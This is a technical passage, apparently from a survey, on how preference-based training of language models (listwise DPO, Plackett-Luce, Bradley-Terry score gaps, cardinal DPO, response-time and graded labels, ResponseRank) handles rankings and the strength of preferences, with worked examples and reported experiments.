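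Developers who care most about the top places can add weights. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes one such method, LiPO, which weights each pair by how much it contributes to a chosen measure of ranking quality.

### The list version of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues also derived DPO for rankings, by putting its score into the Plackett-Luce formula. Every factor compares responses to the same prompt, so the term Z(x) cancels, as it does for pairs. Writing s_i for β log(π(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x)), the loss is

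loss = −∑ log [ e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + … + e^(s_K)) ]

with the sum again running from i = 1 to K − 1. For two responses this is ordinary DPO.

For example, suppose there are three ranked responses and β = 0.1, and training has made the first response 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, left the second unchanged, and halved the probability of the third. The scores are 0.041, 0 and −0.069. The first response is chosen from all three with probability 0.350, and the second is then chosen over the third with probability 0.517. The loss is 1.71, down from log 6 = 1.79 at the start, when all six rankings were equally probable.

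Recorded rankings can be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) protects against these errors by also considering the ranking that would produce the largest loss. That ranking always sorts the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to search through every possible order, of which a list of five has 120.

### Rankings as survival times

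The Plackett-Luce formula is identical to the likelihood used to fit the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics for studying how long patients survive (Nagpal, 2025, *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*).

A hazard is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet experienced it. The Cox model assumes that each patient's hazard is a shared baseline, which may change over time, multiplied by a personal factor e^f, so the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant. To estimate f, one goes through the deaths in order and calculates the probability that each death happened to that patient rather than to someone else still alive. The shared baseline cancels, so this probability is the patient's e^f divided by the sum of e^f over everyone at risk at that time. Multiplying these probabilities gives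 the Plackett-Luce formula, with patients ranked by order of death.

The running time of AI-generated code, one of Nagpal's examples of a measurable utility, is a better fit for preferences. If faster is better, the program that finishes first ranks first. Suppose program A has twice the strength of program B, and 60% of B's runs are still going after one second. Constant hazard ratios then imply that 0.6² = 36% of A's are. The same squaring applies at every other time, so A stays ahead and the two curves never cross.

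Nagpal warns that the model will probably misjudge preferences when the curves do cross, and expects this with polarizing topics. For example, half of the readers rate a joke 5 out of 5 and the other half rate it 1. Everyone rates one plain answer 3 and another plain answer 4. The joke beats each plain answer half the time, which would require all three to have the same score, but the second plain answer always beats the first. The best fit to all three pairs predicts that the second plain answer beats the first 82% of the time, instead of always, and beats the joke 68% of the time, instead of half. (Avoiding crossed curves is not enough to make the model correct, since the hazard ratio must also stay constant.)

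Nagpal also suggests that absolute ratings could be used to recover the distribution of utilities as well as their order. In survival analysis, statisticians use the observed times to estimate the baseline that cancels out of the likelihood, and ratings could serve the same purpose for preferences. The paper is a short theoretical note and does not test this idea.

### Groups that rank differently

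Polarized ratings often come from groups of people with different tastes. A mixture model can account for this by fitting a separate set of Plackett-Luce scores for each group and estimating which group produced each ranking. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that short rankings may not contain enough information to determine the mixture. If there are k groups and each ranking has at most 2k − 1 responses, some different mixtures produce the same data. With two groups, ruling this out therefore requires rankings of at least four responses.

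In one example, two equally large groups rank four responses, one as A > B > C > D and the other as B > A > D > C. If annotators see only three of the responses at a time, the data look the same as if the groups ranked them A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D. Any three responses include A and B or C and D, but never both pairs, so the data can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

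Collecting longer rankings is expensive, so MoPLEx lengthens existing ones. The base language model writes extra responses, and the method places them below the ones annotators ranked, without ordering the extra responses among themselves. This placement is an approximation. In a check on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two. The method then alternates between estimating which group each ranking belongs to and refitting the groups' scores. To save computation, it scores only a few responses exactly and estimates the others from the slope of the score.

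Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They treated UltraFeedback's four criteria, which include helpfulness and truthfulness, as separate groups, and used only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings. MoPLEx identified the right group for 70.9% of rankings, whereas three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models each did so for about 27%, barely better than guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of response pairs correctly, compared with 58.2% for DPO and 63.3% for LiPO. On a second dataset, with pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles, it ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.7% for DPO.

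To see which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version of MoPLEx | Pairs ordered correctly (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Pairs instead of lists | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One group instead of four | 65.5% |

Modeling the groups contributed the most. The 3.4-point advantage of lists over pairs is less certain, because results varied by almost 3 points between training runs and each version had only three runs.

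### Lists against pairs

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) compares several ways to use the same rankings. Its framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with any suitable model of choice, such as Plackett-Luce or a Mallows model. A Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less probable the further they are from it. In the paper's version, each step down the central ranking multiplies an item's chance of being chosen by a constant φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the chances for three responses are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality.

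This model uses only ordinal information, but the loss that Tang and Feng trained with depends on score gaps. A strict count of misordered pairs has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a sigmoid. The resulting loss has its largest gradient for pairs with nearly equal scores and almost none for pairs whose scores are far apart in the wrong order. Bradley-Terry's log loss has its largest gradient for those badly misordered pairs. Giving them little weight is an advantage if many of them are labeling errors.

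For the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. A judge model then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 models on two public tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Training data and model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Same, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate | Training hours |
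|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst response, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| All pairs implied by the top two places, DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Top two places, Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Top two places, Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

Splitting the rankings into pairs gave the worst results and took the longest. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, so this version trained for far more steps, and overfitting may explain part of its poor result. Plackett-Luce on lists beat DPO on raw win rates, but the correction for answer length removed its advantage on AlpacaEval 2.

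The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the use of lists. The Mallows loss reached 48.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.5% on Arena-Hard using only the best and worst responses, slightly better than Plackett-Luce with lists. Ranking the top three or four of the five responses gave about the same results as ranking the top two, perhaps because lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart.

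Even the raw advantage of lists depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Llama models on Arena-Hard, DPO won 25.9% of comparisons, Plackett-Luce with lists 24.9%, and Mallows with lists 25.8%. Mallows trained on pairs did best of the proposed methods, at 27.4%.

Haldar and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, with the same number of training steps for pairs and lists. They measured how closely a trained model's probabilities reproduced the order of five responses, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. A reward model had supplied the correct order here too. For Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, the correlations were:

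| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO on lists | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Ranked divergence, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Ranked divergence, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Ranked lists gave better results than pairs at every model size, but only by 0.005 to 0.013, and for the middle-sized model the difference is within the statistical error. The team's own ranked divergence objectives improved the results much more.

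These objectives treat the high-ranked and low-ranked responses as samples from two distributions and train the policy to tell the two apart. Total variation and reverse KL are two ways to measure how far apart the distributions are. The procedure takes a response at place i as a good example and compares it with responses at lower places j > i. It weights the good example in proportion to the number of responses below it, and each lower response in proportion to j − i. Each response's score enters the loss separately, whereas DPO uses the difference between two scores.

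The weight j − i is a crude preference distance because it assumes that adjacent places are equally far apart in quality. This assumption can be very wrong. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the reward model's average scores for the five model configurations that wrote the responses were 18.7, 17.6, 17.3, 16.7 and 4.0. The first four are within 2 points of one another, and the last is almost 13 points below the fourth.

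## What a score gap means when only the order is recorded

A Bradley-Terry score gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another. It doesn't measure preference strength, meaning how much better people think the chosen response is. The typo example gave a score gap of 4.6 because 99% of people picked the clean copy, but their preference may be very slight. Now suppose two answers take opposite sides on whether parents should spank their children. If half of the readers strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the score gap is 0, just as it would be if no reader had a preference.

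Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare the typo with a medical error. An answer with accurate health information would also beat one with dangerous advice almost every time, so Bradley-Terry gives the same value to correcting either error.

How consistently people choose one option over another is still evidence of how strongly they prefer it. People asked to pick the brighter of two lights make fewer mistakes as the difference grows, and people asked which of two colors they like more choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this pattern perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. If the noise is about the same in every pair, a larger score gap means a stronger preference.

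Inferring the size of a quality difference from the share of judges who prefer one response fails when some responses are harder to judge than others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows this with samples of handwriting. Suppose the judges' impressions of samples A, B and C have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 1.5, then 71% of judges prefer the better sample in each pair, although the second difference is 50% larger. Thurstone thought that equal noise was a safe assumption for lifted weights but not for English compositions, which resemble chatbot answers much more than weights do.

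### Averaging over people

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer answer B by 5 units, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score. But B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units. The sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps, so someone who prefers B by 5 units chooses it only slightly more often than someone who prefers it by 3.

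Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this problem arises for any formula that is not a straight line: two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility this can cost. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let the person choose A over B with probability σ(k × difference), where a larger k means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, then for every training method there is a population in which the best policy has at least

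(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

times the average utility of the policy that the method selects. With k = 5 the factor is 2.5. For the standard method of fitting one reward model to everyone, the worst case is at least about k when k is large, and it can grow exponentially with k once training also has to keep the policy close to its starting point. These figures describe the least favorable populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

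Asking each person a second time would help. In the spanking example, people would almost always repeat their answer, whereas indifferent people would repeat theirs only half the time. Halpern and colleagues report a more general result, that under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population.

### When choices determine the gaps

If the noise model is correct, many repeated judgments of each pair determine the score gaps for one person, or for people who share the same utilities.

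How often people choose the worse response indicates the size of the score gap. If people always picked the better response, A would win every time whether it was slightly or vastly better, and any scores in the right order would fit the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise therefore reveal more about a reward function than noiseless comparisons. They add that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that under these ideal conditions the choices also determine the best policy, as long as people can see everything that matters.

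Without noise, the order of outcomes can be too little information to make even one decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Everyone ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whatever the size of the prize. But the risky action is better only if the prize is worth more than 10.

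The noise model is an assumption that cannot be verified from choices alone. Suppose a person's mood varies, so that A seems worse than B by 1 on six days out of ten and better by 3 on the other four. B wins 60% of the comparisons, although A is better by 0.6 on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that without assumptions about the noise, we can't infer anything about preferences from choices. They propose recording how long each choice takes, because people decide faster when the difference is large. In this example, the person would choose A quickly and B slowly, which would show that the noise is lopsided.

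Large gaps are also hard to measure. A gap of 4.6 implies that the lower-scored item wins one in 100 comparisons, and a gap of 6.9 implies that it wins one in 1,000, so a hundred judgments of the same pair are too few to distinguish the two gaps reliably.

### What a network fills in

Language-model data rarely contain even two judgments of the same pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast these data with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of different language models. The arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, the items compared are single responses. A dataset with N responses typically has N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing in only one, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of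 N log N comparisons.

A reward model gets around this shortage by estimating scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, a suitable network's score gaps approach the true ones. They represent each prompt and response as a list of numbers and assume that the true score changes smoothly with these numbers. They also assume that the noise in people's choices follows the Bradley-Terry model and that few pairs have extremely lopsided choice probabilities.

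Suppose the training data contain 1,000 different pairs in which one answer has a typo, each judged once, and the clean answer wins 990 times. A network that can recognize typos will learn a score gap of about 4.6 for such pairs. If the data also contain 1,000 pairs in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose, and the safe answer wins 990 times, the network will learn the same gap for those. The network learns from single judgments of many similar pairs instead of repeated judgments of one pair, but the gap still reflects how consistently people prefer one answer rather than how strongly they prefer it.

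Generalization can even give a gap the wrong sign. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that multiply fixed features by learned weights. For some sets of responses, the fitted model scores response A below response B even though everyone prefers A. This can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and the comparison between A and B may have little influence on them.

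Some developers collect several judgments per pair but train only on the majority choice. A vote of 51 to 49 and a vote of 99 to 1 then produce the same label, so the training data no longer show even how consistent the preference was.

When no set of scores can reproduce the true choice rates, the score gap between two responses also depends on the other responses in the data. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 55.5% of its comparisons and B wins 69.5%, so B gets the higher score even though A narrowly beats it.

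### The case for learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that score gaps don't have to matter. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses needs only their order, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true scores preserves it. The paper calls the goal of recovering this order "order consistency." Bradley-Terry training serves this goal but also fits the choice probabilities, which may be a harder problem than necessary.

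Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. They split each pair into two examples, label one response "won" and the other "lost", and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone. The log-odds of "won" serve as the score, which estimates how likely a response is to beat a randomly chosen opponent rather than the one it faced.

They also proved that a model whose order agrees with nearly all the noisy labels will usually agree with the true order. But the theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the labels. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If their judgments are independent, no model could match more than about 84% of such labels.

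The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs, with responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model provided the preference labels, with Bradley-Terry noise added to its choices. Each newly trained reward model then selected its highest-scoring response out of 500, and the original reward model scored that response. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their results fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

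These results support the argument in the setting it was designed for. Picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiments could not detect harm from gaps of the wrong size.

### What the gaps do to a policy

Reinforcement learning uses the gaps directly, because the best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β). With β = 1, a gap of 1 gives a factor of 2.7 and a gap of 3 a factor of 20. The table shows the result at β = 1 for three responses that start out equally likely:

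| Scores of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

All three sets of scores have the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy. The first two differ only in scale, which a developer could correct by changing β. With β = 0.1, the first set would give the policy in the second row. No choice of β makes the second set equivalent to the third, because the relative sizes of their gaps differ.

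The size of the gap matters even more when the better response is rare. Suppose the starting model produces a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise. With β = 1, a score gap of 3 raises the probability of the good answer to 17%, and a gap of 6 raises it to 80%.

The size of the score gaps also affects how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of the scores over a policy's own responses, which equals half the average squared gap between two of them. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it rises tenfold when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. In a simplified setting, a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy, yet learn faster from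 one that is almost completely inaccurate. In their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model with a larger variance sometimes gave better results than the true reward. They rescaled the rewards before comparing them, so differences in units alone don't explain this.

One response is to discard the learned gaps. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a calibrated one that, like a percentile, depends only on the order and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting model's responses. But this gives every prompt the same spread of scores, whether the responses differ in layout or in whether they would poison someone.

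Even correctly estimated Bradley-Terry gaps may not be the right ones to optimize. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that optimizing the raw scores gives equal gains equal weight, although improving a bad answer is usually worth more than improving a good one. The paper measures each score r from a reference point chosen for the prompt, then replaces it with log σ(r). Raising a score from −2 to 0 then adds 1.43, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. This transformation preserves the order of the responses but changes which policy is best.

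### A proof that order data are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum proved that order data cannot always identify the better of two policies. The proof has four premises:

1. The developer has consistent preferences over whole policies, which satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The value of a policy is then the sum, over all prompts and responses, of π(y | x) × r(x, y). An important prompt simply has larger differences in r.
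2. The data show only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The labels contain no errors.
3. The training method receives these data and a set of feasible policies, and must select one of them.
4. The method succeeds only if it selects the best feasible policy for every possible preference and every feasible set.

Suppose only two policies are feasible, and they differ on only two prompts. Policy 1 gives a safer answer to a medical question, and policy 2 gives a better-written cover letter. One developer values the safer answer at 10 and the better letter at 1, so prefers policy 1. Another values them at 1 and 10, so prefers policy 2. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they would label every pair identically. Given the same data, the training method has to select the same policy for both, so one developer gets the policy they like less. More comparisons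 would not help, because they would agree on those as well.

The argument depends on a trade-off between the safer answer and the better letter. If a third policy produced both, the two developers would prefer it, and the order would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of those increases could be random variation or overfitting. The KL penalty creates a trade-off in any case, because the sizes of the gaps determine how far the policy moves from its starting point on each prompt.

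### Training on the size of the improvement

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences by asking five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. Their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), computes the score gap Δ as DPO does but replaces the log loss with (Δ − w)², where w is the stated amount.

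The first experiment followed the proof closely. Two policies gave different answers to only three prompts, so labelers could judge each pair of answers and also choose between the policies as a whole. DPO and CDPO each learned a single number that set the weight of each policy in a mixture. CDPO put more weight on the labeler's preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16 (a tie counted as right for both). This is the most direct evidence that the stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the team had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

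The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO used the exact difference between the reward model's scores for each pair, and DPO used only the sign of that difference. Responses from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CDPO earned about 50% more reward than those from the same model trained with DPO. CDPO also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. This setup is a best case for graded data because the distances had no noise and the evaluation used the same kind of score.

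The third experiment trained on the human judgments. The first five rows show how often each trained model scored the preferred response higher on held-out pairs, and the last shows wins against a GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
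| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to guessing on the full set of pairs, and the results depended heavily on β. The table uses β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, CDPO got 65% of all pairs right and DPO 50%. With β = 0.25, both got 34%, worse than guessing. CDPO did better on the weighted measures at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

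### How far the proof reaches

The theorem assumes labels without errors. With Bradley-Terry noise and many repeated judgments, the two developers in the proof would produce different data. The first would choose the safer medical answer almost every time and the better letter only 73% of the time, and the second would do the reverse. The theorem therefore does not contradict the results showing that score gaps can be recovered from noisy choices.

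Whitfill and Slocum reply with two strong objections: real datasets usually have one judgment per pair, and choice rates would not measure importance anyway, as the typo shows. They also argue that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of stated amounts, whereas the amounts they collected were more sharply peaked. This argument is weaker because the model describes the noise within a single pair, not how preference strengths vary between pairs.

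The theorem also doesn't apply when a developer uses a reward model only to choose among finished responses to one prompt. Picking the best answer to a medical question doesn't worsen a cover letter written for another prompt, so there is no trade-off between prompts and the order of the responses is enough.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of ordinal data. In standard utility theory, a person's choices between gambles are enough to reveal the relative sizes of their utilities. Skalse and colleagues apply this result to reward learning, where comparisons between gambles determine the total reward of each course of action, up to a choice of zero point and unit. In the example with the prize, asking whether the person would take the risk shows whether the prize is worth more than 10. In the proof, the developer could settle the matter with one ordinal answer by choosing between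 the two policies. Such questions are hard to ask about real language models, which differ on far more than two prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide which of two leading models they prefer.

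## How preference strength is measured

Asking people to choose between whole models is impractical, but developers can still measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. They have six main sources for a preference distance, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Source | What it records | What a developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better" | The steps between grades are equal, and everyone uses them alike |
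| Separate ratings | A rating for each response, say from 1 to 5 | Every step on the scale is worth the same |
| Agreement | How many annotators prefer each response | People disagree only when the difference is small |
| Response time | How long a choice takes | Faster choices come from stronger preferences |
| Comparison of comparisons | Which of two preferences is stronger | People can weigh one difference against another |
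| Another model | The gap between the model's scores | The gaps have the right sizes as well as the right signs |

### Graded labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected graded labels from three to five annotators for most pairs of responses. The labels ran from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). Annotators could mark both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences.

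The annotators often disagreed. The team measured their agreement on direction and strength with a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. The raw labels scored 0.489, and the team then filtered them in three steps:

1. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another.
2. They removed the 10% of pairs for which even these three labels were more than 2 points apart. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points.
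3. They averaged the three labels and removed the pairs whose average rounded to 0, such as −1, −1 and 1. These made up 22% of the samples.

The first two steps raised kappa to 0.843, and the third raised it to 0.878. These figures overstate how reliably people grade, since the first two steps keep labels because they agree with one another. The second step can also remove pairs on which people hold strong and opposite views, as in the spanking example, because labels such as −3, −3, 3 and 3 fail it. The third tends to remove pairs of nearly equal responses, although they would be the best examples of a small distance.

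Weak grades may also be more sensitive to the order in which people see the responses. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and "slightly better" labels account for 3.7 of those 5.1 points. (Stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.)

Even perfect agreement would not show that the grades are evenly spaced. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 makes "much better" three times as strong as "slightly better", but an annotator might consider it ten times as strong. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used the HelpSteer3 data to test a weaker claim, that strong grades predict what another person will choose. They withheld one annotator's label for pairs where all the other annotators preferred the same response. The withheld annotator agreed with the others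 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

The perfect score may come from filtering. If the labels for a pair can differ by at most 2, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, no pair can have both a −1 and a 2, so the withheld annotator has to agree whenever the others' average is above 1. Khorasani and colleagues also note that their test cannot distinguish a larger difference in quality from a less noisy judgment.

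### Separate ratings

The HelpSteer2 annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale before grading their preference between the two. The graded preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between ratings. This is probably partly because annotators chose a grade just after giving the ratings and stayed consistent within a single sitting.

Rating differences matched preferences much better when the preferences were strong. Of the strongest preferences, 93.4% came with a rating difference of 3 or 4. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record these preferences. Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, converting ratings into preferences produced comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models.

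Subtracting one rating from another cancels an annotator's general leniency, but it doesn't correct for how much of the scale they use. An annotator who rates two items 5 and 1 may see no larger difference between them than one who rates them 4 and 2.

### Agreement among annotators

Measuring preference strength by how many annotators agree has the same weakness as using a Bradley-Terry score gap. Two responses that differ only by a typo would get a large distance because almost everyone prefers the correct one, even if only slightly, while an evenly divided vote would get a distance of zero however strongly people felt.

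Annotator agreement is also a rough measure of preference strength when few people vote. If each annotator has a 75% chance of picking A, four annotators will all pick A 32% of the time. A developer would then record the largest possible distance for a fairly close comparison.

### Response time

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn response time into a measurement of preference strength with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person comparing A and B accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts toward A at an average rate d, the difference between their scores. The person picks A when the total reaches 1, or B when it reaches −1. This gives

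P(A beats B) = σ(2d)

average time = tanh(d)/d

where tanh(d) = 2σ(2d) − 1. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(d), and therefore

d = average choice / average time

The choice probability is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different unit. Response times help most when d is large. Raising d from 3 to 6 raises the probability of choosing A from 99.8% to more than 99.999%, a change that would take many choices to detect, but it halves the average response time, from 0.33 to 0.17 units. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times add information particularly when preferences are strong.

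With only one judgment per pair, a developer has to predict the average time people take to choose from the content of the pair. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss in which small errors in this prediction have only a second-order effect on the scores. They proved that for linear score models, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the scores, but only polynomially when decision times are added. Their experiments used synthetic data and preferences between images.

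Response times are harder to interpret for text because the recorded time includes reading, which depends on the length and difficulty of the responses, and because cautious people wait for more evidence before choosing. The model also measures d in units of noise, so it does not solve the typo problem, since a reader who spots the typo may choose at once without caring much about it.

### Comparing comparisons

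The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof label every pair identically, but they would answer differently if asked whether the safer medical answer is a bigger improvement than the better cover letter. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of DPO to train on answers to such questions. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 method that helps people make decisions by comparing differences in attractiveness.

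The answers are ordinal, but they limit how large the gaps between responses can be relative to each other. Suppose response A is worth 10, C is worth 0, and B is somewhere in between. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for B over C, then B is worth less than 5. Comparisons with other responses can narrow the range. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) cites a 1955 theorem that, under certain assumptions, the order of all the differences between scores determines the scores up to a choice of zero point and unit.

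The wording of the question affects what is measured. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, ask people which of two pairs is easier to distinguish, then ask for a preference on only that pair. This should take less effort because people skip the harder judgment. But a typo may be easier to spot than a subtle medical error, so ease can be a poor guide to importance. Feng and colleagues found their method most promising in classical control tasks, where differences in behavior may be a better guide to differences in value.

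It is unclear how reliably people can answer such questions about text. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the annotator. It labeled 7.9% of cases as ties, and in the rest its answers matched the order of the score differences in UltraFeedback 75.4% of the time. Language models had also assigned those scores, so this result measures agreement between models.

### Scores from another model

A model can supply preference distances for an existing dataset without new human labels. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generation, assumes that a reward model ranks images as people would and uses the gaps between its scores as distances. Even if the ranking is correct, those gaps may not match how strongly people prefer one image to another.

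The gaps may still help identify reliable pairs. In the image experiments, pairs with large gaps were better for DPO training, and pairs with small gaps made the results worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. A 125-million-parameter model labeled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident gave an accuracy of 67.7%, measured by a reference reward model, compared with 65.9% for all its labels and 64.4% for human labels. Neither experiment tested whether twice the gap means twice the preference strength.

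*LRHP* (2024) bases the distances more closely on human judgment. People grade a small set of pairs on a four-point scale, and a model trained on those grades predicts the rest.

### How ResponseRank works

Many of these signals are easier to trust within a group of similar comparisons. A fast annotator may take less time over a difficult choice than a slow annotator takes over an easy one. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of the strengths within each group:

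1. Divide the comparisons into groups in which the signal has about the same meaning, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its score gap Δ should be positive.
3. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest (for response times, from fastest to slowest), and add an artificial last item, the anchor, with a fixed value of 0.
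4. Train the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett-Luce model, using the score gaps in place of the scores.

For a group of two comparisons, with gap Δ_1 for the stronger preference and Δ_2 for the weaker, the probability of the ranking is

P = e^(Δ_1)/(e^(Δ_1) + e^(Δ_2) + 1) × e^(Δ_2)/(e^(Δ_2) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor's term, e^0. Without the anchor, gaps of −1 and −2 would fit the ranking just as well as gaps of 2 and 1, even though negative gaps reverse both preferences.

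Swapping the two gaps makes no difference to the Bradley-Terry loss, but it changes the ResponseRank loss:

| Gap for the stronger preference | Gap for the weaker preference | Bradley-Terry loss | ResponseRank loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
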